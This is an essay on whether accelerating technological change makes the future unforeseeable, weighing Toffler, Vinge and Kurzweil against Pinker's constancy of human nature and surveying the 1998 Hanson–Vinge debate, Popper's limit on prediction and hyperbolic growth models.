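# Does accelerating technology make the future unimaginable? The evidence from history and human nature

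## The claim that the future is unimaginable, and the reply from human nature

Accelerating change is the idea that technology, and much of human life along with it, changes at an ever-increasing rate. Fast change alone doesn't qualify, since a society could change quickly for centuries at a steady pace, like a car holding a hundred kilometres an hour. Many people who think the pace is increasing also believe that the world some decades from now will differ so much from the present that nobody alive can picture it. An old reply, called the constancy argument here, is that human nature has stayed much the same through every earlier upheaval, so the future will be recognisable however much technology changes. Human nature here means the motives, emotions and mental abilities that people share across cultures and periods.

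In its strongest form, the first position is that past some level of technology, nobody can know anything useful about the world that follows. Forecasters can work only from experience, and if every decade brings more change than the last, their experience becomes outdated sooner each time. The novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later tied the claim to machines more intelligent than people and to a "technological singularity", a point at which change becomes so rapid that human affairs as we know them end.

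Defenders of the constancy argument can accept all of the inventions. They can still point out that much of what people want to know about a future society (what its members will quarrel over, whom they will miss, what stories they will want to hear) depends on human minds, which change much more slowly than technology.

### A century of "faster than ever"

More than 1,000 architects and planners came to London in 1910 for an international town planning conference, according to Whyte's *The 1910 Royal Institute of British Architects' Conference*. Daniel Burnham, the American architect who shaped much of modern Chicago, told them that the pace of development had increased immensely within fifty years. In the popular version of the speech, reprinted in Shaw Local's *Make no little plans* (2024), he warned that "our sons and grandsons are going to do things that would stagger us". He still wanted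 bigger plans, because he thought a good diagram, once on paper, outlives the person who drew it.

Others made claims like Burnham's in that decade. The historian Henry Adams was trying to express the acceleration of history as a numerical law, and the educator David Starr Jordan, in *The Call of the Twentieth Century*, told young men that the new century had arrived with "a rush of energy that no century has shown before". But Jordan also said that the century would bring the same joys and sorrows as any other, and the same marrying and folly, because times are alike in the way that men are alike. He thought centuries differ in emphasis, and that this difference is slight but all-important. So both positions were in circulation before the First World War, and one speaker could comfortably hold both.

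The best-known version of the claim comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memoir *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. This is Ulam's summary rather than a quotation from von Neumann, and it describes how things appeared without forecasting a date. Von Neumann himself wrote in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune*, that technological evolution was still speeding up and that the earth was becoming too small to absorb the effects.

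Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) brought the idea to a mass audience. The title is his name for the disorientation he thought people suffer when too much change reaches them in too short a time. Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into roughly 800 lifetimes of about sixty-two years each. People spent 650 of those in caves. Writing has existed for the last seventy, mass printing for six and the electric motor for two, and most of the goods in daily use date from the 800th. He also quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding, who said, "Almost as much has happened since I was born as happened before", and the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who thought the rate of change had outrun imagination. Toffler treated the constancy argument as a symptom of future shock. He thought middle-aged people who told themselves that youth had always been rebellious were denying a change that frightened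 them.

Toffler conceded that there is no absolute way to measure change. He counted four cities of a million people or more in 1850, nineteen in 1900 and 141 in 1960. For economic growth he used a much shorter period. French industrial production rose by only 5 percent between 1910 and the Second World War, then by about 220 percent between 1948 and 1965. The earlier period includes a world war and the Depression, and the later one begins during the recovery from another war, so the contrast depends a good deal on the years Toffler chose. A later assessment of the book on the website Resilience similarly criticizes him for starting his city and energy trends in 1850 but basing the growth argument on the post-war boom.

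People have said for more than a hundred years that change is accelerating. If it really has been, each generation was right to say so, and the long history of the claim doesn't make it an illusion. But the repetition does weaken the inference from feeling that the pace is unprecedented to concluding that the future is unimaginable. Burnham's listeners, Toffler's readers and people today can all have that feeling, and none of them can tell from it alone whether prediction will fail in their own decades.

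### How recently people began to expect change

Burnham and Toffler assumed that the future would differ from the present, but for most of history hardly anyone did. In *Visions of the Future*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1996) divided the whole human past into three phases according to how people pictured the future.

In what Heilbroner calls the Distant Past, from prehistory to about 1700, people expected no material change for most of humanity. In Yesterday, from roughly 1700 to 1950, science and capitalism made the future look promising. In the current phase, Today, expectations are mixed because the same forces now also look dangerous, and he names Hiroshima and Chernobyl among the reasons.

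*The Future of Humanity* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, adds a reason why the first phase lasted so long. Technology developed too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime, and nobody had the detailed histories or carbon-dated excavations that would have revealed the trend. Many cultures found it more natural to think that history moves in circles. *Something To Look Forward To* (1995), the economist Paul Krugman's review of Heilbroner's book, argues more bluntly that people before 1700 expected no progress because they had no reason to. The subjects of Louis XIV ate no better than those of an Assyrian king some 2,800 years earlier, because population growth had offset every gain in technique. Krugman also disputes when Today begins. If it begins when educated people stopped believing that the future would be better, he argues, it can hardly begin later than the First World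 War, and certainly not later than the Depression and the rise of fascism.

The dates are loose, then, but the early boundary is hard to dispute. For tens of thousands of years people did not think their own times were changing beyond recognition, and their times were in fact barely changing. The belief appeared when such change began. So it is false that people have always believed this, as a simple version of the constancy argument claims.

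### What kind of growth?

Much of the confusion about acceleration comes from mixing up different curves. In exponential growth, a quantity grows by a constant percentage per period, so its doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so doubling times shrink and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit. Here is an invented example of each, beside a quantity that grows by the same amount every decade.

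| Year | Steady: adds 1 per decade | Exponential: doubles every decade | Hyperbolic: infinite at year 60 | S-curve: limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 6 | 32 | 6 | 10.9 |
| 60 | 7 | 64 | infinite | 13.0 |

The hyperbolic quantity takes thirty years to double, then fifteen, then seven and a half. At year 50 it has only just caught up with the exponential one, and ten years later it becomes infinite. No real quantity can do that, so a real trend like this must break before then, and the formula gives no information about what happens instead. Mathematicians call such a point a "singularity", the word Ulam used. The S-curve stays close to the exponential for the first twenty years, so someone with imperfect data at year 20 would struggle to tell which of the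 two they were on.

The word "acceleration" causes the most confusion when growth is exponential. The exponential column accelerates in absolute terms, since each decade adds twice as much as the one before, but its percentage growth rate is constant. Each decade also adds as much as the entire stock that existed when it began. Boulding's remark about his own lifetime would therefore be true of everyone living on an exponential curve with a short doubling time, whenever they were born, so it doesn't show that the twentieth century was a unique midpoint.

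The writers in this tradition moved between these meanings. In an article on atomic defence, von Neumann estimated that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase in ten years. That is very fast but quite regular exponential growth. Toffler calculated that output in the rich countries was doubling about every fifteen years, so that a person of seventy would live among thirty-two times as many goods and services as at birth. (Seventy years is slightly less than five doublings, so the exact figure is nearer twenty-five.) This is also exponential growth, but Toffler added that the doubling times were shrinking, which is a much stronger claim and needs separate evidence.

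If output in the rich countries had doubled every fifteen years from 1670 to 1970, it would have doubled twenty times, and output in 1670 would have been about one millionth of what it was in 1970. That is absurd, so growth must once have been far slower, and the percentage rate must have risen at some point. Determining whether it is still rising requires data.

### Pinker's argument for a familiar future

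The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known modern case for the constancy argument in *Life in the Fourth Millennium* (2000), a short essay in *Technology Review* about what life might be like in the year 3000. He begins with two kinds of forecast that he treats as equally foolish. Victorian experts declared radio and flying machines impossible, and post-war experts promised domed cities and nuclear vacuum cleaners. He thinks people who expect an utterly foreign future repeat the post-war mistake, because they leave out human nature, the one element that stays constant.

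That element is a mind with a good deal of structure from the start. Pinker argues that people can learn only because they have innate circuits that learn in intelligent ways and emotions that make them want to learn. He therefore rejects the idea that the mind is a blank slate on which the environment writes. The innate structure includes concepts of space, time, small numbers, living things and other minds; feelings about things, such as curiosity and disgust; feelings about people, such as love, guilt and pride; and instincts to communicate by language, gesture and facial expression.

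Pinker expects this equipment to last another thousand years because evolution favours whichever variants leave more offspring and does not push a species towards greater wisdom. A radical change in human biology would need people with some trait to have more babies, worldwide, for thousands of generations. A millennium holds only about forty generations, so this part of his argument looks sound. Genetic engineering is the obvious way to change people faster, and his argument there is weaker because it relies on a forecast about public taste, which has changed much faster than the human genome. He says it is "far from certain" that people will redesign themselves, and his evidence is that genetically modified soybeans already repel them.

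From constant minds Pinker infers a series of fairly specific things:

- **Schools.** Children speak and see by instinct, but nothing in their evolution prepared them for written language or mathematical calculation. Education will go on needing disciplined work and a skilled teacher, whatever the technology in the room.
- **Science and philosophy.** Curved space-time will always offend common sense, and the way molecules give rise to feelings may stay a mystery to minds like ours. People will go on arguing about abortion, animal rights and euthanasia.
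- **Computers.** Machines entered daily life because engineers bent them to fit the human mind, with windows, icons and other make-believe objects that suit a tool-using, visual primate. Pinker expects more of the same, with computers that understand speech and recognise faces, and not a remaking of people to suit computers.
- **Friendship.** People long for company face to face. E-mail and online shopping will spread only until the extra convenience no longer makes up for the lost pleasure of being with others. If there are transporter rooms, he writes, they will be packed at Thanksgiving.
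- **Fiction.** Relationships also contain conflicts of interest, which surface as jealousy, sibling rivalry and status-seeking. These will keep people awake at night and supply the plots of their stories in whatever medium they prefer.

The idea that human nature stays the same is ancient. In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides wrote that sufferings like those of the civil conflicts in Greek cities would keep returning, with varying severity, "as long as the nature of mankind remains the same". David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, advised anyone curious about the Greeks and Romans to study the French and the English, though he allowed that custom and education explain why manners differ between ages and countries.

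Pinker's first paragraph weakens his case. He says that the world of 2000 would have been inconceivable to earlier people, both because of its gadgets and because slavery, despotism and blood feuds had disappeared from large parts of the planet. Yet by his account human nature stayed the same throughout. So a constant human nature was compatible, at least once, with a thousand years of change that nobody at the start could have conceived. He concedes something similar near the end, when he lists confident statements about human nature that proved wrong, including that war and the political inequality of women were inevitable.

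Shared motives are still a decent guide to what people will want and what will hurt them, but a poor guide to the institutions people will build, which account for much of the difference between the years 1000 and 2000. Pinker's wording is often more careful than his title suggests. He says that if human nature does not change, life "may be more familiar than the futurologists predict", which is a comparison with predictions that were sometimes very odd.

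### Three questions in one dispute

Toffler and Pinker are often answering different questions, though they seem to contradict each other. The questions are whether change is faster than before, whether anyone can foresee its results, and whether people will stay recognisable. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the other two.

Von Neumann is the clearest proof, since he took a view on all three in the *Fortune* essay and rightly saw no conflict between his answers. He thought that technology was accelerating, that its social effects could not be predicted, and that experience suggested most first guesses about them were wrong. He also thought that people stayed the same. Human reaction times and habits fixed the time scale of most activities, so faster machines had mainly led to larger operations, not shorter ones. His one source of hope was also a human trait, which he called the species'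 "congenital ability to come through".

The speed of change does not determine how predictable the future is. Computing capacity that doubles every year changes very fast, but the trend is easy to extrapolate. In Heilbroner's Distant Past, material life barely changed, yet people felt that an "impenetrable veil of ignorance" hid the future from them, in his words quoted in Times Higher Education's *Peeping over the parapets* (1996). They could expect to keep using the same plough, but they did not know whether there would be a famine the next year.

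Whether change seems to be speeding up can also depend on what is measured. In *Future Shock* (1971), an essay against Toffler's book, the computer scientist John McCarthy separated the pace of technology from the pace of change in how people live. A nuclear power station is a great technical advance, but it makes no difference to the person who presses the light switch. But between 1890 and 1930, electric light, central heating, the telephone, the car, films and radio all came into common use, and with them came suburbs, dating by car and middle-class homes without servants. McCarthy judged that technology had altered daily life much more slowly in the thirty years before he wrote. He thought the stress of the late 1960s was real, but that people blamed it on machines when its causes were social and political. His evidence is a list of inventions and a personal judgement of their effects,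 and is no more rigorous than Toffler's. Still, it shows that two informed people could look at the same decades and disagree about whether life was speeding up because they were measuring different things.

Foreseeability comes in degrees. A forecaster who can rule out even one scenario, or has grounds to call one outcome likelier than another, already has some ability to predict the future. Defenders of the unpredictability claim therefore have to show that even such modest knowledge becomes impossible. Prediction also does not always get harder with distance in time. In Bostrom's example, a traveller's position after an hour may be hard to guess, although it is quite predictable that she will have arrived after five. The constancy argument, in turn, has to show that what stays constant is informative about the future. People may still be jealous of their siblings in a thousand years, but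 a forecaster could infer very little from that about how they will be governed or what work they will do.

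## Whether faster change makes the future unknowable in principle

A long record of failed forecasts would show that prediction is hard, but not that it becomes impossible past some level of technology. The claim that it becomes impossible needs its own argument, and most people who make the claim borrow one from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University. Vinge (1993) presented it in a few pages in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium.

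### Vinge's wall

Vinge's first premise is that technology will soon produce minds more intelligent than people. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces might link a person so closely to a machine that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. All but the last depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge extended that trend and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast still has four years to run. The best-known argument that prediction will fail therefore depends on a dated forecast made by extending a trend.

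The next premise is that such minds would speed up progress. Vinge argued this by analogy with evolution. Most animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, because the only test of a new design is whether the animals that have it survive. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that did this much faster than people would be a similar advance. They could also design better minds, which would design still better ones even sooner. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion".

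Vinge concluded that people would have to throw out their old models of the world. He used his famous phrase, "an opaque wall across the future", to describe the experience of science-fiction writers who tried to write specific stories about technology. They found that their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable, and sooner than they used to. This is interesting testimony, but novelists need an unusual amount of detail about the future. They have to know what their characters want and how they talk, while a forecaster may only need to know whether such beings will exist.

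The argument also needs a further step, because its two premises lead to very fast change and very clever machines but do not show that the future becomes unknowable. Vinge knew that speed alone would not make it so. He noticed that von Neumann, in the conversation Ulam recalled, seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhumanity the essence of the matter. Without it, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

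Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A human-like mind running a million times faster would have only "weak superhumanity", while a mind with "strong superhumanity" would differ in quality. To show why speed can't substitute for quality, he asked whether a dog's mind running very fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living".

The missing step is the claim that a mind cannot foresee what a qualitatively greater mind will do. Vinge did not keep to this strictly, since he guessed at what strongly superhuman beings would be like. He thought they would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, be able to copy and merge parts of themselves, and have self-awareness that grew or shrank to fit the problem.

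### Kurzweil's curves

Ray Kurzweil based his forecast of a singularity on the assumption that technology is predictable. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argued that progress accelerates because each stage of technology supplies the tools for building the next. Any one method follows an S-curve, but as it levels off, engineers move to a different method with its own S-curve, so overall progress continues.

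Kurzweil's main example is computing. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, applies only to integrated circuits, and he expected it to end by 2019. Integrated circuits followed electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that a thousand dollars would buy in 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Exponential growth would make a straight line on the scale he used, but the line bent upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

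People often summarize the law as steady exponential growth, but Kurzweil claimed more than that. His model begins with two assumptions: the power of computers is proportional to the knowledge of how to build them, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use. Together they give ordinary exponential growth. He then added that spending on computers also grows exponentially. Now the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially, and the result is what he called "double" exponential growth. (The formula he printed for this case multiplies out to something slower, an exponential in the square of time, but his equations do lead to a double exponential, and so does the curve he fitted to the machines.)

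A curve of this kind grows faster than an exponential, because its doubling time shrinks, but unlike a hyperbolic curve it never becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's fitted curve implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2050. He used it to predict that a thousand dollars of computing would match one human brain around 2023 and all human brains together around 2049. Whether real data follow such a curve and how his predictions turned out are empirical questions. The predictions matter here because they show that he thought accelerating growth could be forecast.

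The law's reasoning has two weaknesses. First, Kurzweil inferred that a replacement for each method of computing will appear whenever one is needed, but he based this on only four past replacements in one industry. Second, he extended the law from computing to progress in general. He said the pace of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the pace doubles smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. The larger problem is that there is no unit for measuring "a year of progress." Anyone can count calculations per second per dollar, but the number of fundamental changes of method in a century depends on which ones the historian counts.

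Kurzweil disagreed that life after the singularity is unpredictable. When he wrote his first book in the 1980s, he found it hard to see past the arrival of superhuman machines. After thinking about it for twenty years, he believed that people have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life afterwards. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) added that growth rates will stay finite, and that the change will look like a sudden break in history only to people who have not enhanced their minds. He expected most other people to merge with their machines and keep up.

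### Three schools that share a word

In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute blog, 2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
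| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than people will make a future different in kind | Only an equal mind could foresee what such a mind will do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and ability shoots up to physical limits |

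Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and makes predictions for 2099. The strong Event Horizon claim implies that this person must fail, because they are trying to outguess a superior mind. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that the curve is wrong, because progress would speed up once transistors did the thinking in place of neurons. Yudkowsky was annoyed by writers who mash all these claims into "Singularity paste". Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and noted that Vinge's own essay used several.

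Kurzweil's and Vinge's views are compatible up to the moment when superhuman minds take over research. Vinge even needed the smooth hardware curve to get his dates. After that moment they can't both be right, because Kurzweil expects the curves to continue and Vinge expects the future to become unknowable. A popular account that combines Kurzweil's dates with Vinge's unknowability has to explain why the curves would hold until that moment and then fail.

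The Event Horizon school illustrates its argument with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The school argues, more or less correctly, that a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. But a beginner playing against it could predict the result with great confidence without foreseeing any of its moves, knowing only that its programmers built it to win and that it plays far better than beginners do. The example therefore supports the claim that we can't predict the steps a superior mind would take, but not the strong claim that everything about the future is unknowable.

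### The 1998 exchange

The most careful early examination of Vinge's idea was *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which the economist Robin Hanson organized by e-mail. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed for two weeks in September 1998.

Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, distinguished between verticality (extremely rapid technological development), superintelligence, and unpredictability. He doubted that the future would be unpredictable even if the other two came true. He thought it unfortunate that some people had built unpredictability into the definition of a singularity, because doing so created a mental block.

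Under the unpredictability claim, as Bostrom pointed out, people not only know little about the later world but cannot know more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since they could not foresee how any present action would affect the world after it. The claim could still be true, because there may be events that nobody can steer. But it is hard to hold it and also recommend care, as Vinge did. In 1993 he compared humanity to people who are about to start an avalanche and can still choose the initial conditions, some less harmful than others. He admitted that the right nudge may not be clear, but choosing between nudges only makes sense if someone has at least a faint idea of where each one leads.

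If nothing about the future were predictable, even people who plan to adapt rather than predict could not prepare for it. The policy scholars Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argued that preparing for the future requires resilient institutions and an ability to learn from experience, not accurate prediction. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom replied that lessons from experience are useful only if they will still apply, and that identifying a resilient institution requires predicting what it will withstand.

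In the 1998 exchange Bostrom also offered some predictions of his own:

- A superintelligence would probably spread into space in a roughly spherical wave, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
- If several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would predict part of their behaviour.
- The builders of the first superintelligence would pass on their values to it, and its great power would then shape the world to fit those values. A short list of values that the builders might plausibly hold would therefore give a short list of futures.

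The last of these is the boldest and the least certain, because it depends on builders passing on the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake would prevent this.

He also distinguished predicting what a future society would do from imagining what its experiences would be like. Someone might know that a future society maximizes pleasure but have no idea what its pleasures feel like. In that sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, even if much of what they did was predictable.

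Hanson's comment disputed Vinge's goldfish analogy. He denied that understanding comes in levels, with no creature able to comprehend the level above its own. Goldfish fail to understand people, he argued, because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything, whereas people have general language and reasoning methods that let them follow nearly any idea if it is explained in enough detail. He gave the example of quantum computers, strange devices about which researchers had learned a great deal in a few years of serious thought. He thought the view ahead "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a sharp horizon, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the admirers who used the word "unknowable" to shut down analysis.

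Hanson makes a good argument against the ladder, but it proves less about forecasting, because understanding an idea once someone has explained it is much easier than thinking of it first. A capable thirteenth-century mathematician could presumably have learned calculus from a patient teacher, but none foresaw it.

Vinge conceded a surprising amount in his reply. He restated his position as two claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible within some years if technical progress continues, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still leaned towards the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him. On that view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's,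 and it would experience the results of an enormous unconscious apparatus as extraordinarily good intuition. He had chosen the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it, and he insisted that nothing there becomes infinite.

He also suggested what to watch for. If programmers kept building large systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet that the systems would become too complex for them and the singularity would not arrive. If the most powerful hardware came to need non-deterministic methods closer to biology, it probably would. Today's strongest AI systems are neural networks that engineers train on data, which is much closer to the biological approach. A forecaster who can name the signs of an event years in advance can predict something about the approach to it, even if he thinks the aftermath is unknowable.

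Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the discussion list, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but he still disputed the timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might become very hard to envision, but Vinge expected that much change within a few years. Hanson read him as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of human brains, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. The evidence about computers is weaker than it looks, since computers in 1998 did calculations for researchers but hardly any of the research itself. The evidence about brains is strong, and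 it means that fast change can have causes other than a new kind of mind.

In his final message, *Singularity*, which Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge (1998) wrote that his two points left the form of the post-human world "not at all specified or restricted". He repeated that faster human minds alone would give only weak superhumanity, because their owners would not become much greater within themselves. Hanson then gave up on a focused debate, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. That fairly describes what remained of Vinge's position. The exchange began with the claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable and ended with the weaker claim, which Vinge accepted, that it is harder to understand than earlier futures were.

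### What nobody can know in advance

An older argument for a limit on prediction does not depend on superhuman minds. The philosopher Karl Popper set it out in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws scientists could use to predict its course. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge.

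The central step is close to a matter of logic. A physicist in 1890 who predicted the theory of relativity in full, with reasons for believing it, would have been discovering the theory rather than forecasting it. Popper thought the same limit applied to calculating machines that try to predict their own future results, so even a superhuman mind could not foresee its own discoveries, though it could perhaps foresee human ones.

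Popper's argument supports the unpredictability claim better than the goldfish comparison does, but its conclusion is narrower. Popper said that it leaves room for many social predictions, such as an economist's forecast that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery before anyone makes it, but it leaves open whether we can know that discoveries of some kind are likely, or how much they will improve a measurable quantity. Kurzweil made both kinds of forecast. He guessed that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would succeed the flat chip, and Popper's argument should make people distrust that guess because it is about the content of a discovery. Kurzweil's curve for calculations per dollar forecasts a measurable quantity and doesn't depend on the guess.

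A forecaster can also know physical limits without knowing what will be discovered. Sandberg points out that a civilization expanding at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so any growth that needs space or materials must eventually become slower than exponential, however clever the civilization becomes. Physics also limits the storage capacity of a one-kilogram object with a radius of one metre to about 10^43 bits. Such limits are only as reliable as our present knowledge of physics, which may change, and Vinge remarked that some barriers thought immutable may turn out to be misconceptions. Still, a limit that has survived a century of attempts to break it deserves much more confidence than a guess about the next century's devices.

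Incentives also persist when technology changes faster. If a cheaper way to do something valuable becomes possible, many people will want to use it, and a forecaster can predict this without knowing what the new method will be. Vinge relied on this reasoning when he argued that no government could stop progress towards superhuman machines, because every advance in automation would give too great an advantage to whoever made it.

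Broad capabilities are harder to foresee than limits but easier than inventions. Bostrom proposes that if research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to sand pouring into a box. Where the sand falls determines which corner fills first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. Engineers can then investigate which capabilities the laws of physics allow by calculating and simulating how machines that nobody can build yet would work. The conjecture would be false if some important basic capability were possible but always too difficult to achieve, and it gives no dates. It also doesn't cover what people will do with a capability, which Bostrom thinks is often harder to predict, so it is of limited use for predicting daily life.

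### What speed adds

If knowledge grows faster, more of the world in twenty years will depend on things that nobody knows today, so forecasts will reach Popper's limit sooner. By Kurzweil's reckoning, if the pace of change doubles every decade, the next twenty-five years will contain a century of change at today's rate. Someone looking twenty-five years ahead would then face roughly the same difficulty as someone in a steadier world looking a hundred years ahead. That would be a serious loss of foresight, but the difficulty would be of a familiar kind. Physical limits and incentives would not stop applying any sooner, and a few quantities may remain easy to extrapolate over the whole period.

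Only a new kind of agent could change technology fast enough for the unpredictability claim to begin to look plausible. Kurzweil described scientists a million times more intelligent than today's and a million times faster, who would make a century of progress in an hour. An ordinary person's forecasts about their technology would be out of date within hours. But as long as people do the thinking, the speed of human thought limits the pace of change, as does the time needed for laboratory work and construction. Even very fast minds would have to wait for experiments, as the philosopher Max More pointed out in the 1998 exchange.

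A new kind of agent could also arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a simple model, which he credits to Yudkowsky, where human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. For a long time the machines are so far below people that hardly anyone notices their progress. Then they pass through the fairly narrow range of human ability, and the change looks sudden even though the rate is constant. The world after that would be as strange as the one Vinge described, so acceleration is neither sufficient nor necessary to produce his wall.

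Greater ability makes an agent's route to a goal harder to predict but its success easier to predict, provided that the forecaster knows the goal. Bostrom's traveller has a destination and the means to reach it, so her arrival is easier to predict than her route. Deep Blue's victory was likewise easier to predict than its moves. If a superhuman machine's goals were unknown, forecasters could rely only on physical limits and on whatever can be said about capable agents in general. They could say much less about the machine than people can now say about one another, but they could still say something, which fits Vinge's "qualitatively less understandable" better than it fits his wall. Faster change among human beings limits forecasters less, because people still have recognizably human goals.

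## Whether growth and invention are faster than ever

The longest numerical record of human change is gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Estimates start in 10,000 BCE with about 4 million people, each living on the equivalent of $400 a year in 1990 prices, for a total of $1.6 billion. The first doublings probably took thousands of years. In 2019 the total was about $74 trillion, double the 2000 figure.

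Nobody in this debate denies that the percentage growth rate rose enormously over that period. Participants disagree about whether it rose along one curve that still points upwards or in a few separate jumps, and about why it stopped rising around 1960.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave the single-curve view its standard explanation. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, and everyone can share them because an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. He also assumed, following Malthus, that for most of history better technology fed more people but did not make them richer for long. Together these assumptions form a loop in which more people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and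 more output supports more people. The population's growth rate should then be proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Population growth averaged less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. It reached 2 percent in the 1960s. In his main regressions, each extra billion people was associated with growth about half a percentage point faster.

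Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Larger regions started with more people, so they should have been further ahead by 1500, and broadly they were. The Old World had almost five people per square kilometre, the Americas about a third of a person, and Australia far fewer. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer puts the odds of the four regions still inhabited falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24. That is suggestive, but four regions is a very small sample, and larger land masses also have more plants and animals to domesticate.

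David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, extended the idea from population to output. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) shows why growth tends to speed up in an economy that invests in its own technology. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. The economy can then invest four times as much, so in the next generation each input rises by four units, from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Standard growth models produce steady growth instead because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does.

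Roodman also added random shocks, because history includes plagues and collapses as well as inventions. His fitted model can generate alternative histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE. In one of twenty runs, output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, while in others it still has not by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths, which is a good fit for an equation with so few parameters.

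### When the curve reaches infinity

The core of the model, leaving out the shocks and a small term for depreciation, is

g = aY^B

where g is the growth rate, Y is gross world product, a is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger.

The time left until infinity follows in a few steps. When Y grows by 1 percent, g grows by B percent. Since Y grows at the rate g, the growth rate itself grows at the rate B × g. It follows from a line of calculus that 1/g falls by exactly B every year. Growth becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, so the time remaining is

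1/(B × g).

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55. At 2 percent growth, 1/g is 50, and 50 divided by 0.55 is about 91 years. Counting from now, that gives a date of about 2117.

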